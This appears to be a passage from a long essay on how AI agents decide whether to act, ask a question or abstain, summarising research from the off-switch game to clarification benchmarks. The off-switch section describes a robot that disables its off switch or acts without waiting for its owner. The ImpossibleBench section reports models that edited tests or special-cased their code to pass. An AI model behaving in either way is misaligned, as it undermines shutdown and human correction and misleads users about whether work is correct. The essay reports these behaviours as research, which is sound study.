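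For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive the gain as

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the owner lets the robot act, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the owner overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because the owner is more likely to approve better actions. For the confident robot and the owner with β = 1, this comes to 0.05 − 0.28 = −0.23.

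A designer might make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, so that it nearly always waits. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this makes the robot less useful, because it gives too little weight to what it has observed about its owner and so proposes worse actions. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can have reason to act without waiting for its owner's decision, even when the owner is perfectly rational, if the two know different things. Suppose a delivery is worth 10, except that rain ruins cargo that isn't waterproof and makes the delivery worth −30. The owner can see whether it is raining, but only the robot knows whether the cargo is waterproof. If the owner sees rain and thinks both kinds of cargo equally likely, the delivery has an expected utility of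 −10, so the owner switches the robot off. A robot with waterproof cargo therefore does better by leaving without waiting. It would have no reason to do this if it could tell the owner about the cargo and the owner believed it.

### Uncertainty without learning

A machine that is unsure what people want won't necessarily be cautious. Michael Cohen explains why in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post on the Alignment Forum. If an agent doesn't expect any future observation to change its beliefs, it behaves as if it were certain of the average of all the utility functions it considers possible.

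Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 50 or −48, so its expected utility is 1, with a standard deviation of 49. A robot that can ask a reliable owner acts only if the owner says the action is worth 50. It therefore expects 0.5 × 50 = 25, so asking is worth 24. A robot with the same beliefs and nobody to ask acts immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about ordinary planning problems, where replacing the uncertain reward with its average doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

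Cohen suggests considering expected information gain instead of uncertainty. This is an improvement, but Tuisov's objection to choosing computations by information gain also applies here. A robot has a reason to delay acting only if it expects information that could change what it does. It could expect to learn a great deal about its owner's taste in music and still have no reason to delay mowing the lawn.

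Cohen also thinks that expected information gain falls to zero "pretty fast" over time. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the theorem Cohen cited covers only the limit and doesn't give a rate. Cohen answered that he believed the total expected gain over all time is finite. That would limit how much the agent can learn, but the agent could still do much of that learning late.

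Once the robot expects to learn nothing more from its owner, it gains nothing by waiting, and if the owner sometimes makes mistakes, it gains by disabling its off switch. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right utility function. Shah would accept such a machine, which he calls "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that it does what people want but would stop them from shutting it down. He worries more that the robot's hypotheses might never have included the true utility function, or that the robot might misinterpret its observations.

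Suppose all the robot's hypotheses assign an action a value of 1 or 3, but its true value is −5. The owner reaches for the switch. If the robot allows for human error, it will treat this as a mistake, because the owner is wrong under all its hypotheses. Further questions won't help, since Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Like the video game player who was unaware of a possible action, the robot is unaware of a possible utility function, and it has stopped looking for others.

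The robot doesn't have to know its owner's wishes exactly before it stops learning. As Shah points out, a household robot can do a good job without working out the best possible cleaning schedule. But the off switch doesn't protect against errors that remain when the robot stops expecting to learn.

### Which question to ask

A robot in the off-switch game has only one thing to ask, but the agent in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) must choose among many questions for a human operator whose attention is limited. The paper defines the gain from an answer as the value of the agent's new plan minus the value of its old plan, both calculated from what the agent believes after the answer. Suppose the agent valued plan A at 50, and the answer shows that A is worth 20 and plan B is worth 30. The agent now expects 20 less than before, but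 the answer has gained it 10, because it would otherwise have followed A.

The agent uses the myopic rule, which chooses questions by their average gain. This rule is the best one for an agent that may ask only one question and must then stick to its plan. In one small simulated world, questions chosen this way improved the result by 0.715 on average. Random questions improved it by 0.382, and the best single question in hindsight improved it by 0.740.

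*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) compares this rule with one that reduces uncertainty. The agent knows how the world works but not what the operator wants, and it can ask what the operator would do in any given situation. Under the uncertainty rule, the agent asks about the situation in which it is least sure what the operator would do, regardless of how likely it is to reach that situation or how much a mistake there would matter.

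In the first experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 441 squares containing two sources of reward or penalty. There were 2,500 possibilities for where these were and which kind each was, and the agent could ask up to five questions. The results depended on the discount factor, which is the weight of a reward relative to one received a step earlier:

- At 0.2, when only the next few steps mattered, choosing by gain was better throughout, and the uncertainty rule did about as well as random questions.
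- At 0.9, choosing by gain was better for the second to fourth questions.
- At 0.99, the uncertainty rule was better for the fourth and fifth questions.
- At 0.999, choosing by gain was better again.

The agent that chose questions by gain asked about squares near its starting point when the near future mattered most, and about the region where it would end up staying when the distant future mattered most. At a discount factor of 0.99, neither region dominated its questions. Under both rules the agent plans only one question ahead, so choosing by uncertainty can produce a better sequence of questions than choosing by gain.

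The second experiment used a driving simulation with infinitely many situations, so the agent could only assess a random sample of questions. Assessing a question's uncertainty was about 200 times faster than assessing its gain, because calculating the gain involves making a new plan for each possible answer. When the agent had less than about three seconds to choose a question, it did better choosing by uncertainty, because it could assess many more candidates. With more time, it did better choosing by gain.

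A hybrid did at least as well as either rule at every time limit. It ranked 16 random questions by uncertainty, then calculated the gain of each in that order until time ran out. The hybrid also did best when the agent asked several questions in a row with about two seconds for each, and the ranking added only about 4% to the computation.

This suggests a use for the LessWrong commenter's idea of treating spread as a signal. If the agent already knows what the operator would say, the answer is worthless, so low uncertainty is a quick reason to reject a question. High uncertainty only makes a question worth assessing. The evidence is limited, though, because the operators were programs that followed a policy consistently. A later comparison, *Shared Control with Black Box Agents* (2024), also found trade-offs between utility-based and entropy-based rules for when to ask.

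### When people ask

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people ask questions roughly as decision theory recommends. In the first experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. The bar had two kinds of drink, with either two or four of each. Participants knew either that the customer almost certainly wanted one kind or that both were equally likely. They could list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer was looking for.

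With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With only four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but when unsure they more often listed all four drinks instead.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is another name for the expected value of perfect information. Listing the right kind of drink is worth 1, listing the wrong kind is worth 0, and listing everything is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the loss from giving a long answer. If ε is the probability of the less likely preference, the expected regret of the best answer is whichever of ε and δ is smaller. The table uses the average values that they fitted to the data, with the probability of asking worked out from their formula:

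| Condition | ε | δ | Expected regret | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, unsure | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, nearly sure | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, unsure | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, nearly sure | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

With only four drinks, the bartender can limit the possible loss by giving a safe and fairly short answer, so resolving the uncertainty is worth little. The model fitted much better than versions that left out either uncertainty or the length of the answer. It didn't explain why participants who were unsure tended to favour whichever kind of drink the story mentioned last.

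In the second experiment, 120 participants responded to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take various actions. Any uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but a third possibility made no further difference. Raising the harm from a mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added about 4 points.

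This looks more like a threshold than a calculation of expected regret. If opening a wrong cabinet loses L, the expected regret rises from L/2 with two cabinets to 2L/3 with three, but the ratings for asking didn't rise with it. Ratings for acting directly did fall as uncertainty increased, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity to the degree of uncertainty. But some of the fall may simply be because participants rated each cabinet separately, and any one cabinet is a less likely choice when there are three.

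### Language models that calculate the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language models that help people with vague requests. Before each turn, their method works as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want or each answer that might be right.
2. It proposes several questions with a fixed set of replies, such as yes and no.
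3. It predicts the reply to each question under each possibility, and then works out how its probabilities would change after each reply.
4. It uses these probabilities to apply the myopic rule, and either asks the best question or acts.

The experiments used four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, with a correct answer worth 1; diagnosing one of 15 diseases, with a correct answer worth 10; choosing a flight for someone whose earlier choices the model had seen; and shopping online from a description with details removed. They compared this approach with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model reported a certain level of confidence.

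Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes. If asking lowers utility by 0.05 and raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point, that increase is worth 0.1 in the medical task and 0.01 in the animal game, so the agent should ask only in the medical task. A confidence threshold ignores this difference. In one pair of medical conversations, a model that asked until it was 90% confident stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-based method continued to the thirteenth question and got it right. In the animal game, the value-based method stopped after eight questions with a correct guess at 55% confidence, and the threshold method asked nine more questions to confirm it.

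The table gives the scores of GPT-4.1 on the two guessing tasks. The figures are consistent with adding up the average results of ten animal games and one diagnosis:

| Rule for asking | Each question costs 0.01 | Each question costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The model decides | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 |
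| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 |

Asking a fixed number of questions worked slightly better than the value-based method when the penalty per question was small, but the best number changed with the penalty, and someone had to find it by trial. The value-based method needs only the penalty as an input. In the flight task, it averaged 1.5 questions and matched the reward from always asking four. In the shopping task, it did about as well as the best threshold.

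The method did worse when the penalty for each question was larger. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing tasks, it scored 1.36 higher than the best alternative at a penalty of 0.05, but 0.90 lower at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. These margins are rough because different tables in the paper give different scores for the same model and penalty. An agent that valued questions correctly would on average do no worse than one that never asked, since it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty. The result suggests that the model's estimates of its questions' value were too high. The optimizer's curse may be part of the reason, and Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnoses than for animals.

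*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of acting first and letting the user correct the result. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure what a request means, answering a question lowers the user's payoff by 3, and correcting a wrong result lowers it by 5. Asking first always loses 3, while acting first loses 5 only 20% of the time, or 1 on average, so the assistant should act. If a wrong action would do irreversible harm worth 100, acting first would lose 20 on average, and the assistant should ask.

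Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method, REVOIR, on ambiguous factual questions. When the first answer was final, methods based on information gain or entropy gave answers of similar quality, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. The researchers also compared the methods on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with users allowed to correct the answer. Only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions, and generally asked even fewer when given more time to reason.

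REVOIR also did well in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects, where users have unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 59% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56% for new users. A model trained to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. Much of its lead in satisfying preferences therefore came from the examples, but it asked far fewer questions even without them.

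In this kitchen, REVOIR has to ask all its questions before it starts cooking. A question about milk is worth much less once the assistant has poured it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that the value of a question should depend on its timing, and that earlier decision-theoretic work on language models had not measured this.

### Possibilities missing from the list

All these calculations start from a list of possibilities. In the guessing games, Dong and colleagues give the model the complete list of animals or diseases, so the right answer is never missing. REVOIR has to make its own list. A language model reads the conversation, proposes a few interpretations of the request (five in the factual task), and scores how well each one fits what the user has said. It can propose new interpretations after every message, so the user's answer can reveal one it had missed.

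Being able to ask a person helps only if the assistant asks. Suppose someone tells it to order a chocolate cake for Sam's party. Its interpretations of the request differ on the number of guests and the start time, but all lead to the same order. None includes the nut allergy that Sam recently developed. Every reply the assistant simulates leaves the order unchanged, so it assigns zero value to every question, even "Is there anything else I should know?", and orders the cake without asking.

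A designer could add an entry for "something I haven't thought of". If it has a probability of 5%, and ordering the cake would then lose 40, a question that reliably reveals the missing fact is worth up to 2. As with the catch-all option for unknown actions, someone has to supply the probability and the loss.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found a way to check the probability against data. In their system, KnowNo, a language model suggests several possible next steps for a robot, and the system adds the choice "an option not listed here". It then uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide which choices to keep:

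1. The designers collect many tasks for which they know the right choice. If the model failed to suggest the right step, the right choice is "an option not listed here".
2. They record the probability that the model gave to the right choice in each task, and find a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach (or whatever success rate they want).
3. In a new task, the robot keeps every choice whose probability reaches the threshold. If it keeps a single listed step, it carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

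If the new tasks are like the earlier ones, the robot keeps the right choice about 90% of the time, including tasks where the right step was missing. This bases the extra entry on data, unlike a guess of 5%. But the guarantee is an average over tasks, and it may fail in an unfamiliar building or with a new kind of request.

KnowNo's threshold also doesn't depend on the stakes. A robot unsure which of two identical cups to bring would ask, although either would do, but it might not ask if it was 95% sure which of two bottles held medicine. It seems sensible to combine the two approaches, using conformal prediction to check whether the list is likely to be complete and the value of information to decide whether that matters. The designers would still need to estimate how bad it is to act when the right option is missing.

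### Asking about facts that matter

Recent models do poorly when they have to work out for themselves what information they might be missing. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning problems such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. The model gets a request and incomplete or outdated records. A simulated operator knows the missing facts, for example that one vehicle has to be back by 10:00 today.

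Tang and colleagues calculate how much each fact matters by finding the plan that does best in the worse of two cases, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. The loss that remains under that plan is the fact's value. This worst-case measure doesn't require a probability. In a candy-making problem, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but its value is zero because the best recipe stays the same. The price of maltose changes the best recipe, and its value is 9.3% of the best profit.

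The benchmark pairs many of the facts that matter with look-alikes. One vehicle's return time changes the best plan, for example, while another's sounds just as important but makes no difference. Tang and colleagues also gave each model the same problems with all the facts included. A loss of 0 means that the plan is the best possible, and a loss of 1 usually means that nobody could carry it out:

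| Model | Questions per problem | First plans that can't work | Average loss of the first plan | Average loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The strongest model could solve nearly all the problems when it had the facts, so most of its loss came from failing to learn them. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. This small preference for the facts that mattered disappeared on the 17 larger problems for which the researchers could calculate exact values. On those problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions each and learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

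Some facts would be hard to find even for an agent that calculated the value of each question. In one problem, learning about a 25-minute limit on rides has no value on its own but has a value of 0.141 once the other facts are known, so an agent that looks only one question ahead would not ask about it at the start.

The benchmark's rules also make the task harder than it might be in an office. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "Are there any other constraints?" reveals nothing. Tang and colleagues chose this rule because the model could otherwise get all the facts at once. A real dispatcher might well answer that question by mentioning the vehicle due back at 10:00, and it may be the best question available to an agent that doesn't know what it is missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) criticises language models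 for falling back on generic questions that yield little information, which is often fair but may not be in a case like this.

The operators in the main tests were programs, but Tang and colleagues first recorded 79 sessions with 19 people as operators. When the model proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, often just saying that the plan was wrong. An unadjusted language model playing the operator left it out only 7% of the time, so the researchers adjusted theirs to behave more like the people.

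Dong and colleagues also relied on simulated users, as did Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. REVOIR is the most exposed to this difference because it acts first and then depends on the user's correction being informative. "That's wrong" is enough to identify the right meaning when a request has two possible meanings, but it leaves four to choose from when the request has five.

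## When every listed option is unacceptable

An agent may have to notice, without being told, that every option on its list is bad, which is the problem pjeby raised on LessWrong. What it should do then depends on what "unacceptable" means. An option can be worse than a fallback such as stopping, worse than looking for something else, or against a rule that holds whatever the alternatives are.

### Three meanings of "unacceptable"

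Suppose a delivery drone can't reach its customer. It can land in a field, land on a flat roof, fly home, or circle for a minute to look for an empty car park, which it has a 50% chance of finding. If it doesn't find one, it lands in the field. Landing in the car park is worth −10 and crashing is worth −500. If a motor is failing, the drone has a 5% chance of crashing while it circles and a 30% chance on the way home.

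| Action | Expected utility, sound motor | Expected utility, failing motor |
|---|---|---|
| Land in the field | −40 | −40 |
| Land on the roof | −60 | −60 |
| Circle, then land | −25 | −48.75 |
| Fly home | −5 | −153.5 |

With a sound motor, the field and the roof are both unacceptable because flying home is better. A maximiser needs no special rule for this, as long as someone has put flying home on its list. If home were out of range, the field and the roof would still be worse than circling, so the drone would search. (This is the comparison with a reservation value.)

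The drone has a failing motor and should land in the field. pjeby said that people with no tolerable choice waffle, but circling for another minute is also an action, and here it is worth less than landing. Circling would be better only if the chance of crashing in that minute were below about 3%. A maximiser takes the least bad option whenever waiting is worse, which seems right.

Suppose instead that the operator imposes a constraint forbidding any action with more than a 1% chance of injuring someone. If only the roof meets this limit, the drone lands there, even though the field is worth 20 more. But if the chance of injury is 2% for the roof, 3% for the field, 3% for circling and 10% for flying home, the drone has no permitted action. A program that looks for the best permitted action will find none, and for a drone in the air, doing nothing amounts to circling.

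The designer therefore has to add a rule for this case, such as breaking the constraint by as little as possible, which would send the drone to the roof. A large penalty for injuries would avoid the empty list but turn the constraint into a trade-off. With a penalty of 10,000, the roof is worth −260 and the field −340, and a valuable enough parcel could justify a greater risk. An infinite penalty wouldn't help either, because every action with any chance of injury would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the drone couldn't distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% one.

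### When to abstain

A program that answers questions has a simpler problem, because its fallback, "I don't know", has a fixed score. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k and abstaining scores 0. If the program's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p).

This is above zero when p(1 + k) > k, so the program should answer only if

p > k/(1 + k).

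The threshold is 0.5 if k is 1, 0.75 if k is 3 and 0.9 if k is 9. If k is 0, any chance of being right is enough to justify guessing. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on errors and rejections in recognition systems.

In general, if being right is worth r, being wrong is worth w and the fallback is worth f, the program should answer when its probability p of being right is above (f − w)/(r − w). Adding the same constant to all three utilities doesn't change this threshold.

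Abstaining is different from answering "none of the above", which is a claim that the list is incomplete and can itself be wrong. Suppose a program gives one listed answer a probability of 35%, the other three 35% between them, and "none of the above" 30%. If errors carry no penalty, it should pick the 35% answer. If the penalty k is 1, it should abstain. It has no reason to pick "none of the above" in either case, even though by its estimate there is a 30% chance that every listed answer is wrong.

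### Why models learn to pick something

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models keep making things up partly because most tests use k = 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 on average if it guesses and 60 if it says "I don't know." If each error subtracted a point, guessing would score 40 on average. Training without that penalty makes guessing more common, because on the 40 questions the model doesn't know, a guess gets an average reward of 0.25 and "I don't know" gets none.

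A model trained only on lists that contain the right answer doesn't need to learn whether an answer is good in absolute terms. It can get a perfect score by comparing the answers on each list and picking the best one.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. (They give the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that applies the abstention rule correctly would then do well at every threshold. According to Moon, a 2026 version of their paper tested four frontier models this way. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains would.

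Moon found that small open models hardly use the threshold when deciding whether to abstain, but respond strongly to the prompt's wording. The experiment tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

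The models might have done this because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by telling them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asking whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A separate program can apply the threshold to a model's estimated confidence instead, but it needs good estimates. Moon calibrated such a program on one set of questions and used it on another. At a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than just adding the line about abstaining.

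Changing the reward in training is another approach. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

### Questions with no right answer on the list

Researchers can remove the right answer from a multiple-choice question to test whether a model notices that every remaining option is wrong. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reported an early test in which GPT-4o recognised about 60% of the time that no option was right, although the prompt allowed it to reply "no answer".

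Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, gave 28 models questions from MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, and replaced the right answer with "None of the above". DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the phrase replaced a wrong answer instead, the models did about as well as on the original questions, so the presence of the phrase alone didn't cause the drop. The drop was smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and then look for it on the list.

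Some questions don't allow this substitution. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about what to call an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind. Without "a fetus" on the list, "an embryo" looks like a reasonable answer because it is the previous stage. They tried to exclude such questions.

The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions of this kind. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong. So part of the improvement may have come from choosing that option more often, not from judging the other answers better.

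Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on medical exam questions. They took 100 questions, replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers", and had a clinician check each one. The clinician confirmed that the new answer was correct for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, reasoning step by step:

| Model | Right out of 68, original | Right out of 68, answer replaced |
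|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, lost the least. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning, since the clinical facts hadn't changed. This is plausible, but the models also had to be fairly sure that four or so tempting answers were all wrong, instead of just finding the best one, and a doctor might find that harder too. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 3 to 19 percentage points.

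More recent models do better but still make this mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if no listed option was valid, and offered 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly every time when the right answer was listed:

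| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Abstained when it was removed | Picked a wrong answer to a question it could solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

With these scores, a model following the general formula should pick a listed answer if it estimates more than a 20% chance that the answer is right, for instance because it may have miscalculated. This might justify some of the errors. But the threshold falls to 11% with a penalty of 0.5 and rises to 33% with a penalty of 2, and when Kim and Jung tried those penalties, no model's error rate on the questions it could solve changed by more than about 1.5 percentage points. These models, like Moon's, seem not to have taken the penalty into account.

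The instructions mattered much more. When the prompt stated the penalty without mentioning that every option might be invalid, Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on questions it could solve rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. The subject may matter too. On a smaller set of questions from many fields, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong answer on 42% of the questions it could solve, compared with 13% in mathematics. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also found large differences between benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of false answers to unanswerable questions on every benchmark, but that rate ranged from 17% to 54%.

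A model could get a perfect abstention rate in Kim and Jung's test by always abstaining. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a benchmark that would detect this. Every question appears in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one without it. The model can abstain in both, but abstaining is correct only when the right answer is missing.

### When no tool fits

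Language models increasingly act by calling functions, such as one that books a flight or looks up the weather. The model gets a list of functions and should decline to call any of them if none does what the user wants. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), the best models declined 80.2% of the time on average when every function was irrelevant, and error rates among open-source models reached 37.5%.

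The mistakes are often near misses, like choosing "embryo" for "fetus". *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model that calls the function closest to the request in topic and makes up any required details the user didn't provide. In its training examples, calling a function that matched the request's topic was always right, so the model never needed to check whether the function did what the user asked.

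Adding examples in which the needed function was missing didn't fix this. Adding near misses, where a function matched the topic but did something else, raised correct refusals from 75.0% to 89.6%, the level of the original model before this training. But the model also became worse at asking for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools.

An irrelevant function can also look suitable because its inputs match the details of the request. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) gives an example in which the function needs a game title and a region, and the request happens to supply "Spider-Man" and "Canadian". Earlier tests largely missed this problem because the inputs of their irrelevant functions usually didn't fit the request either, so their results may be too favourable.

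When a function call would be wrong, it is sometimes better for a model to ask a follow-up question or answer directly than to say that it can't help. *When2Call* (2025) tests whether a model can choose between these three responses and calling a function. Models that weren't trained to make this choice struggled with it.

### Tasks that honest work can't pass

A programming assistant usually checks its work by running tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 isn't prime. The prompt told the models to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test. A model could therefore pass only by breaking these rules.

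ImpossibleBench altered 349 realistic software tasks and 103 shorter programming problems so that no correct solution could pass the tests. One version changed a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one changed result. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer accordingly, or created an object that compared as equal to any text.

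Unlike the drone with no permitted action, the models had an acceptable option, which was to write correct code and let the test fail. The instructions also included "stop and explain", but in the standard setup, reporting the problem didn't end the task. The model had a fixed number of turns, and after each failed attempt it received another message about the failing tests.

Zhong and colleagues then let models that found an error in the task submit a short phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The models' performance on the original tasks fell only slightly.

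Stricter prompts also reduced cheating. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under the loosest prompts and 1% under the strictest. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero on the software tasks, but made the models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the models' performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code tailored to those tests.

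All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The comparison between the two setups is more informative because only the fallback changed.

### Learning to be cautious

The abstention rule requires a sensible value for p, and an agent may have none in an unfamiliar situation. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a program that identifies handwritten digits. Naming the right digit earns 1, naming the wrong one earns 0, and an eleventh action, called asking for help, always earns 0.25. The program should therefore ask for help whenever its best guess has less than a 25% chance of being right.

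In one experiment, an ordinary program learned from digits and was then tested on pictures of clothing. The program picks the action with the highest predicted reward. No digit is the right label for a boot, yet it asked for help less than 2% of the time. It had learned how digits differ from each other, so it treated a boot as a fairly convincing example of one of them.

One remedy is to train many neural networks on the same digits from different random starting points. Their predictions match for digits, because they were trained on them, but tend to differ for boots. The program then looks for a policy that does well under the networks that predict lower rewards. In the "1-of-20" version, it repeatedly draws 20 networks and improves its policy according to the one that predicts the lowest reward.

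Suppose asking for help earns 0.25, and 15 out of 20 networks predict that calling a boot an 8 will earn 0.6, while the other five predict 0. A program that averages all 20 predictions estimates 0.45, so it calls the boot an 8. A program that averages only the five lowest predictions estimates 0, so it asks for help. Averaging the lowest predictions resembles the worst-case rule for a range of probabilities, except that the designer can choose how many predictions to include.

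When the program worked out a separate policy for each picture, the 1-of-20 version asked for help with 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the handwritten letters. The letters it didn't ask about, such as "o" and "s", look like digits. When it had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures, it asked only 29% of the time. On ordinary digits it asked less than 2% of the time and remained at least 96.9% accurate.

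A designer could also have told the program that the eleventh action was safe, or constrained what it may do. Mohammedalamen and colleagues object that nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. Their other tasks therefore have no obvious safe action. In one, a simulated car learns to drive on a road where obstacles appear only on the verges. When obstacles later appear on the road, the ordinary program drives at almost full speed, while the cautious ones slow down and hit fewer obstacles.

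The car slows down because some of its networks happen to predict that hitting an obstacle on the road is as bad as hitting one on the verge. If all the networks had predicted that hitting an obstacle on the road was harmless, even the most pessimistic version would have kept its speed. Caution also depends on the amount of training. With 1% of the digit pictures and slightly noisy rewards, the program didn't learn to ask for help, because it hadn't seen enough evidence that asking reliably gave a reward of 0.25.

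### Asking before a mistake the agent can't undo

An agent can't learn by trial and error to avoid a mistake that ends its work. Suppose a robot earns 1 per day and expects to work for 1,000 more days. An action with a 1% chance of destroying it lowers its expected earnings by about 10, so it should be willing to give up as much as about 10 in earnings for advice that reliably removes the danger. An optimistic learner like URMAX, which tries every action to see what it earns, would eventually try the one that destroys it.

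Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a robot ask an expert when its future reward is too uncertain. During training, the robot learns the average of its total future reward, R, and the average of R². The variance is then

Var(R) = E[R²] − E[R]²,

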